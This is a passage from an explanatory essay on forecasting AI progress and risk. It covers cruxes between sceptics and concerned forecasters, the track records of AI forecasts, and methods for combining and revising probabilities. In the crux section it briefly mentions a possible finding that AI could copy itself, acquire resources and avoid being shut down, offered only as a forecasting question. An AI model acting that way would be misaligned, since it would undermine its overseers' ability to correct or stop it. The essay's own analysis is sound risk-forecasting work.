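They also had different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that their position required this, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen.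 Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong warning sign.

The institute chose the study's participants because they disagreed strongly, so the result doesn't show how most experts would respond to eight weeks of debate.

### Scoring a crux

A good crux is a question whose answer would change people's minds and could realistically turn out either way. Suppose, for illustration, that an optimist gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do any remote office job by 2035, and a sceptic gives 20%. A possible crux for them is whether AI will complete most month-long software projects without help by the end of 2027.

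| | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 60% | 20% | – |
| Forecast after a yes | 90% | 52% | 38 points |
| Forecast after a no | 65% | 12% | 53 points |
| Expected movement | 12 points | 12.8 points | – |

The expected movement is the average size of the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities. For the optimist it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points, and for the sceptic 0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.8. Each forecaster's two possible forecasts, weighted the same way, must also average to the current one, as in 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 65% = 80% for the optimist. If they don't, the forecaster has made a mistake.

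The expected gap after the answer is 44 points using the optimist's probability of a yes, and 50 using the sceptic's. The answer should therefore narrow their disagreement by a little over a quarter on the optimist's estimate, or by a sixth on the sceptic's.

An event that both sides consider nearly certain makes a poor crux, which is why "will this benchmark saturate?" often fails. A dramatic but very unlikely event is also a poor crux. If an event with a 1% chance of happening would move the sceptic's forecast from 20% to 90%, the expected movement is only 1.4 percentage points. Such an event is still worth watching for as a warning sign.

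Rosenberg and colleagues score a question separately on how much its answer would inform one person and how much it would narrow a disagreement. The two scores can differ because an answer that moves both sides' forecasts 10 points in the same direction is informative but leaves the gap unchanged, and some answers would widen it.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should reduce the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%. The sceptics would have the real demonstration they wanted if the answer was yes. If it was no, the concerned group would be reassured, because AI would have advanced for years without this danger appearing.

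Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group's cruxes were mainly about AI safety research, while the sceptics' cruxes were mainly about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups.

A 5% reduction is disappointing but not surprising. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if answering one question could remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Answering several questions might reduce the disagreement more, but the study didn't measure how the questions were related, so nobody can simply add up their effects.

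### When neither side can show the other wrong

One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Philosophers have long debated how much weight to give such changes. They call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

On the conciliatory view, learning that a peer disagrees is a reason to move towards the peer's opinion. David Christensen (2007) gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45, and they have been equally reliable in the past. Neither should stay confident, even if one of them did the sum correctly. Adam Elga (2007) argues for giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. On this view, dismissing a peer's opinion requires a reason independent of the disputed answer, such as knowing that the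 peer is drunk.

The steadfast view allows a person to keep a well-founded belief when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly (2005) argues that a person should believe whichever conclusion the evidence supports. If one forecaster has reasoned well and the other badly, meeting halfway would give weight to the mistake and disregard good evidence. Kelly (2010) later took a middle position, that a peer's opinion counts as evidence but doesn't replace the original evidence.

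Each view has a practical weakness. Conciliation doesn't specify how to calculate the halfway point. Averaging 0.12% and 20% directly gives about 10%, but averaging their log odds gives 1.7%. The steadfast view is little help to people who can't tell which of them reasoned well, since both will usually think they did.

Elga also offers a reason why people in deep disputes often don't change their minds. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither regards the other as equally likely to be right, and the advice for peers doesn't apply. The two groups in the risk study were in a similar position, because they disagreed about how fast the world changes and how much to trust theory. But anyone could use the same reasoning to ignore all opponents by finding enough related disagreements.

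A forecaster can get some of the benefit of both independence and deference by publishing two probabilities, one from their own reasoning and one adjusted for what others think. The first gives independent information to people who want to combine forecasts. If everyone published only the second, the forecasts would converge without any new evidence, and their agreement would look like stronger evidence than it was. The size of the adjustment should depend on whether the people who disagree are as reliable as the forecaster, and their past forecasts are better evidence of that than their views on the disputed question.

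## Checking forecasters' track records

Researchers have scored several large sets of AI forecasts since 2016, and most of the forecasts underestimated progress on tests and tasks. Well-known predictions about products and jobs have more often given dates that were too early.

### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. The median forecasts put many of the milestones within ten years, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) suggested using the results to test individual experts' reliability.

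In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the researchers' forecasts. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. Only one, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range, because AI still had not done it. The researchers had correctly forecast that AI would write the history essay in 2023.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came early and none came late, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. The median researcher expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five milestones that researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

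Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a reasonable-sounding number of years from now rather than a specific date. In the six years between the two surveys, AI improved greatly, yet the typical forecast date moved three years later. Someone who always puts moderately hard tasks about six years away will look accurate if those tasks happen to take six years, so the good result from 2016 may have been partly luck.

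The 2016 forecasts also look worse now than they did in 2023. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. On a reasonable reading, AI reached this milestone by May 2026, when it disproved the unit distance conjecture. Alexander's count could not include the 2016 group's error of about 40 years because AI had not yet reached the milestone.

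### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast a wide range of global risks and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of those 38 were about AI's results on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

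| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because experts tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field.

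Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

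An earlier series of AI forecasting contests had similar results. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. (Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

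### The 2025 AI Digest survey

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the organisers' newsletter or posts on X, and many were early in AI careers and expected very rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
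| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. Others had thought the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores.

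The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because it used an out-of-date starting level. The companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. Three of these questions had a clear answer. The median respondent put the chances of an increase at 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three ratings by a single company are little evidence about forecasting skill, but the respondents did worse here than on benchmarks.

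### Company leaders and Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone who read leaders' predictions of six months as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

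The "90% of the code" claim roughly fits this rule if it referred only to Anthropic. However, the rule describes one period of very fast progress and is hard to apply to longer forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines this forecast sceptically. The forecast was for about two years ahead, so allowing up to three times as long would extend the window to 2031, which is too wide a range to give much guidance.

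Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low. Of five formal forecasts from August 2025, three had outcomes within Todd's stated ranges or on track to be, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Todd did better on METR's 80% time horizon, predicting 6 hours for the end of 2026 when most people expected 3. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026.

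Todd both chose and judged the forecasts, but the conclusion was unflattering to Todd. The comparison also covers a period when progress accelerated, which favors whoever expected the fastest progress at the start. In a period of slower progress, the same groups might rank in the opposite order.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. The *AI Prediction Scorecard*, from the anonymous website Intelligibberish, put Tesla's robotaxi service at roughly three dozen vehicles in spring 2026. By then, Musk was promising "widespread" service by the end of the year.

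The optimists were right that the technology for driverless cars would exist by Musk's date. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, but the service took years to spread. In November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, but it had just paused driverless freeway trips across the country. A forecaster could therefore have been right to expect the first public service in 2020 but wrong to expect driverless cars in most cities even by 2026.

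In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, using a deadline of 2021. Even with a ten-year deadline, it now looks wrong as a forecast about the profession, since hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

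Hinton's remark combined a prediction about a task, reading scans, with advice about an occupation. Radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses. AI could become better at reading many kinds of scan without making radiologists unnecessary, so it is fairer to grade the two claims separately.

### How well AI 2027 has done

The scenario *AI 2027* made many specific predictions, and its writers have graded them several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the pace of change on each measure with the pace in the scenario, where 100% means that reality is on schedule. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, which was about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about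 $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Averaging by category was reasonable, but it affected the result more than any single prediction did.

The score in one category also depended on the graders' own opinion. The scenario had predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, which nobody can measure precisely. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this category scored so low mostly because they had changed their minds about the size of the speed-up. Their change of opinion lowered the scenario's score, which counts against the suspicion that the writers were grading themselves generously.

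By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an outside check from April 2026, found that 27 of 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only 4 were behind schedule, and the other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. Excluding those 22 raises the success rate to 27 of 31, or 87%.

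A measured pace can be used to revise a forecast's dates. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI progressing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take 32 to 51 months, which gives late 2027 to mid-2029. The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant, and it didn't. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount the scenario had forecast for five months later. Someone who had responded to the 65% figure in February by pushing back all their dates would have had good reason to move them earlier again in November.

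### Ten questions that count as two

Suppose a forecaster answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets eight right. If the questions are independent, someone guessing at random would do at least this well about 5% of the time. But questions about AI are often related, because one strong model can settle several of them at once.

If the forecaster's successes on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth about this many independent ones:

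effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. The table also shows the standard error, the typical amount by which a random guesser's success rate differs from 50%.

| Correlation | 10 questions are worth | Standard error | 100 questions are worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 points | 100 | 5 points |
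| 0.2 | 3.6 | 26 points | 4.8 | 23 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 37 points | 2.0 | 36 points |

A success rate of 80% is 30 points above chance. That is almost two standard errors if the questions are independent, but less than one if the correlation between them is 0.5. Asking a hundred questions of the same kind would hardly help, but adding questions from different years and on different subjects would help much more.

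The four AI results in the Persuasion Tournament show the same problem. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But if the four were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, Olympiad gold, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, since a general improvement in language models helped with all four.

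Separate forecasting contests can share errors. Steinhardt's contests and the Persuasion Tournament both included the MATH benchmark over some of the same years, so when both show that superforecasters' forecasts were too low, part of that evidence is the same surprise counted twice.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts that Cotra made in January along with the forecast of METR's time horizon. They cover five areas, each with an easier task that Cotra thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, and it could probably also make a simple story-based game. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably done only the one in mathematics, writing a publishable paper, and it was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

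Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. But both mathematics tasks depended on the same fast progress in that field, and several verdicts were close. Cotra also noted that easily specified tasks are easier for AI than most tasks. The results are a reason to raise the other forecasts a little, and Cotra decided not to mechanically raise the probability of more extreme events.

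### Which forecasts people remember

AI Forecast Ledger tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its eleven predictions had a verdict, and only the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold had come true. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of this list would conclude that people expect too much of AI, but the Persuasion Tournament's AI results suggest the opposite.

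The selection explains much of the difference. Predictions usually become famous because they are extreme, and extreme predictions about the near future are usually wrong. A list of famous dismissals, such as claims that AI would never do something it did a year later, would make sceptics look equally bad.

The sceptic Gary Marcus could be listed among the forecasters who were right or among those who were wrong. He predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as correct. It marks as false a prediction by the programmer Victor Taelin, who offered to bet up to $100,000 that AI would prove theorems as well as Taelin could by then. But when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". According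 to Todd, Schmidt was one of the few people who saw that progress coming.

A better record includes every forecast from a list fixed in advance. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has made roughly ten predictions a year since 2018 and publishes a grade for each. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The report grades its own predictions, but it also publishes its reasons, so readers can dispute the grades.

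Even a complete record like this one is hard to interpret without probabilities. A success rate of 48% would be excellent if each event had a 10% chance and terrible if each had a 90% chance. Many of the report's failed predictions were also right about the direction of change but wrong about the year. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US trade conflict with China within a year. That prediction failed, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls.

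### Benchmarks, products and the economy

A good record on one kind of outcome may not carry over to another. The State of AI Report scored its own forecasts up to 2024, counting partial successes as half. It gave itself 75% for predictions about companies and products, 63% for research, and only 38% for both investment and geopolitics. The last two categories had just four predictions each, so one more success in either would have raised that category's score to 63%.

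Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar difference in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly came true, including that chatbots would develop into AI agents, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. Nardo argues that extending trends works well for capabilities but often fails for political change. As politics and the economy increasingly determine what happens with AI, the best technical forecasters may become less reliable.

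Economic forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The AI Digest respondents predicted too little revenue but too much public concern. Early verdicts on revenue forecasts can also be out of date within months when revenue is growing fast. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades another optimistic forecast, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It put AI revenue well behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year, citing a March 2026 estimate of at most $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion.

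Averaging across subjects can hide such differences in large records. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were consistently too high or too low in some of the most important areas. A platform's good overall calibration is therefore only weak evidence that its AI forecasts are good.

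### From short forecasts to long ones

Two studies give no support for using forecasters' accuracy over a year or two to decide whom to believe about the next few decades. In the Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

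Nobody has yet been able to score the long-term forecasts, so short-term accuracy may still be a useful guide to them. The tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

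## Combining forecasts, stating the result and revising it

Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability that bots will beat the professionals by a statistically significant margin in a Metaculus contest that ends by 31 December 2027. Their estimates are 5%, 20% and 60%. Their track records may not show whom to believe, so the analyst has to combine the three numbers.

### Three ways to combine three numbers

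The mean of the three forecasts is 28% and the median is 20%. A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The forecasts are equivalent to odds of 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5, and the cube root of their product is 0.27, which is a probability of 21%. Averaging the log odds gives the same answer.

The methods react very differently if the lowest forecaster says 0.1% instead of 5%.

| Method | 5%, 20%, 60% | 0.1%, 20%, 60% |
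|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 7% |

The mean is the right choice if one forecaster understands the situation correctly and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, which is the mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10% when nobody can tell which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

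The median is useful when some forecasts may be careless, because one extreme answer can't move it far. Extreme answers move the geometric mean of odds more, which helps if the forecaster at 0.1% has inside knowledge and hurts if that forecaster is overconfident. With the geometric mean, a single forecast of 0% would also make the combined figure 0%, whatever everyone else said.

In one test, the choice between mean and median mattered much less than having several forecasts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues ran an AI forecasting system ten times on each of a set of ForecastBench questions (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025). A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, compared with 0.1140 for the mean of ten runs and 0.1138 for the median. But ten runs of one system probably differ less than ten people's forecasts do. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median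 of human tournament forecasts generally did better than the mean.

Alur and colleagues also tried having an AI supervisor merge the ten forecasts by judgment. The merged forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean. The score improved to 0.1125 when the supervisor instead looked for points of disagreement, searched for facts that would settle them, and changed the mean only when it was highly confident. An analyst with a human panel could similarly settle factual disputes first and then combine the forecasts with a formula.

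### When to push the result away from 50%

None of these three methods can give an answer outside the range of the forecasts, but the right answer is sometimes outside it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two experts who forecast whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads tomorrow. Each has seen one flip land heads and gives a 2/3 probability of heads. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is also 2/3, but if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right answer is 3/4.

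Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by cancelling random errors. It does little to gather the separate facts that different forecasters know. Extremizing tries to correct for this by multiplying the combined log odds by a factor *a* greater than 1:

new probability = *p*^*a* ÷ (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

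In the example with two coin flips, the right factor is about 1.58. A common default is √3, or about 1.73, which would turn the three forecasters' 21% into 9%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the correction can help. The first reason is that random errors pull the mean towards 50%, because a forecast that should be 99% can be much too low but only slightly too high. The second is that forecasters keep their probabilities closer to 50% because they know they are missing information, some of which other members of the group have. The second reason also applies to the median.

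They tested the method on 80 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament with about 2,000 participants and looked for the factor that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters | Method | Best factor | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
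| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert forecasters needed a larger factor, presumably because their forecasts were more cautious. The gains are somewhat overstated, since Baron and colleagues chose each factor using the same questions on which they scored it. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a related formula that works on log odds, developed using data from more than 1,300 experts.

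Later results are mixed. A fixed factor of √3 improved the score of Alur and colleagues' AI system from 0.1140 to 0.1076, and the best factor for superforecasters on the same questions was 1.72, close to √3. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same factor worsened the score of another set of AI forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Baron and colleagues also found cases in which the best factor was below 1, probably because the forecasts were already too extreme. The factor should therefore be based on the same forecasters' earlier results, if there are enough of them.

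For questions about new capabilities, pushing a combined forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 5%, and each finds separate evidence that raises the chance to 20%. Tammet and colleagues' formula multiplies their odds, 0.25 × 0.25, and then multiplies by 19 so that the base rate's odds of 1 to 19, which both forecasts include, count only once. This gives odds of 1.19, or a probability of 54%. Extremizing 20% by √3 instead lowers it to 8%. The same adjustment would have lowered the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold by 2025 to 0.15%.

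The three forecasters in the Metaculus example have probably all read the same contest results. The analyst should not adjust their combined figure without evidence that the forecasters hold different information or are usually too cautious.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure, in which each expert answers 10 to 15 calibration questions about quantities in the field, usually giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. For AI, experts might estimate the best score on a named benchmark at the end of next month.

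The model then multiplies two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how well the true values fit the expert's percentiles. Out of 20 true values, about one should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between that and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above it. An expert gets almost no credit if eight of the 20 fall above the 95th percentile. The second score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by making every range very wide.

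The best evidence for the model comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three quarters of these experts would fail a standard statistical test of how accurately they judged their own uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its statistical accuracy was slightly worse, but its ranges were narrower.

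However, the weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every way of leaving out three questions. Only eight experts ever received weight, and seven of those ranged from no weight to all of it depending on which questions remained. Hemming and colleagues found that weighting can improve judgments but saw "no a-priori guarantee" that it will.

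Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that the evidence for weighting experts by their performance on test questions comes from forecasts of quantities, and that weighting yes-or-no forecasts this way takes many more test questions. They tried weights based instead on other signs of good forecasting, such as the quality of people's reasoning. Most of these methods performed about equally well, and most beat the simple mean and the median.

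Performance weights therefore seem most useful for AI questions about quantities over the next year, such as benchmark scores or revenue. Equal weights are a better default for distant dates, because we can't yet tell from success on short-term questions who is right about the long term. Even with equal weights, the analyst can influence the result a lot by choosing the panel. If a second forecaster at 20% replaces the one at 60%, the mean falls from 28% to 15%.

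### Why 2028 and 2050 do not make 2039

Cooke and colleagues also tested the common practice of averaging experts' medians. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, and the true number was 200. Mixing the experts' full probability distributions and taking the median of the mixture gave a number close to 200.

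Across 570 predictions, averaging the medians gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as mixing the distributions with equal weights did, and 1.65 times as large as mixing them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from mixing the distributions, and the rest came from weighting them by performance.

The same problem affects dates. Suppose one expert's median is 2028 and another's is 2050. The average is 2039, but the first expert is almost sure the capability will have arrived by then, and the second thinks it probably won't have. The analyst instead averages the probabilities they give for arrival by each date.

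| By the end of | First expert | Second expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 2028 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2030 | 80% | 4% | 42% |
| 2033 | 92% | 8% | 50% |
| 2039 | 98% | 20% | 59% |
| 2050 | >99% | 50% | 75% |
| 2065 | >99% | 80% | 90% |

In an example with two experts, the first gives a 10% chance that AI will reach the capability by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2032. The second gives the same chances for 2035 and 2080. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each year produces a mixture whose 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 2027, 2033 and 2065. Averaging their dates instead gives 2031, 2039 and 2056. The averaged dates imply less than a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, while the mixture gives 42%.

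Averaging dates or other quantities directly may be better than averaging probabilities. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two methods give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles (such as medians and 90% dates) always gives a narrower forecast, which can be more accurate. The paper tests both methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation. But in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022), a test at the 5% level rejected the averaged quantiles as statistically inaccurate in 28 of 49 studies.

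Averaging quantiles is more reasonable when experts broadly agree and differ by small random errors, as economists often do about next year's inflation. Experts who put AI milestones decades apart usually disagree about how progress works, so mixing their distributions is safer. The weights can then reflect how plausible each view is. Giving the first expert 70% of the weight would move the median from 2033 to about 2030. Publishing the separate curves also helps, because the mixture alone doesn't show that neither expert holds the combined view.

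### Revising by likelihood ratio

When new evidence arrives, the analyst multiplies the current odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the analyst starts with the median forecast of 20% for a significant win by the bots. Metaculus then announces that the bots led by at least 2 points in the next contest, though not significantly. The analyst had judged such a lead 60% likely if the bots were going to win significantly by the deadline and 20% likely if they weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

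If the bots don't get that lead, the ratio is 40% ÷ 80%, or 0.5, and the forecast falls to 11%. As with cruxes, the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current 20%. A forecaster who would raise the forecast after a good result but leave it unchanged after a bad one should already have a higher forecast.

A newspaper article about the same lead a week later has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Multiplying the odds by 3 again would wrongly raise the forecast to 69%.

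The forecast of 69% would be right if the two results were independent and each had a ratio of 3. Most follow-up evidence is only partly independent, so its ratio depends on how likely the second result was, given the first. For example, after seeing the first result, an analyst might put the chance of a similar lead in another test at 80% if the bots are going to win and 40% if they are not. A similar lead would then have a ratio of 2 and raise the forecast from 43% to 60%.

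The passage of time is also evidence. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within two years, spread evenly over the period, and it hasn't happened after one year, the chance that it will happen by the original deadline falls to about 11%.

### What to write down beforehand

The analyst should decide in advance what each possible result would mean, as Epoch AI did before the Olympiad. This list of indicators starts from the same 20% forecast, and its probabilities are illustrative.

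| Indicator | Chance if the bots will win | Chance if they won't | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bots lead by at least 2 points in the next contest | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| An AI system significantly beats new superforecaster forecasts on ForecastBench | 40% | 20% | 33% | 16% |
| Metaculus starts showing the professionals the bots' forecasts | 10% | 20% | 11% | 22% |

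Each indicator needs a deadline, and the analyst should count it as not having happened if it hasn't occurred by then. The first two indicators overlap, so after either happens, the analyst should re-estimate the other's ratio before using it.

The analyst should review the forecast when results are due and on at least one fixed date, so that it is reviewed even if there is no news. The analyst should keep the old forecasts and record the reason for every change. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the revisions improved the forecast.

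### Words, numbers and confidence

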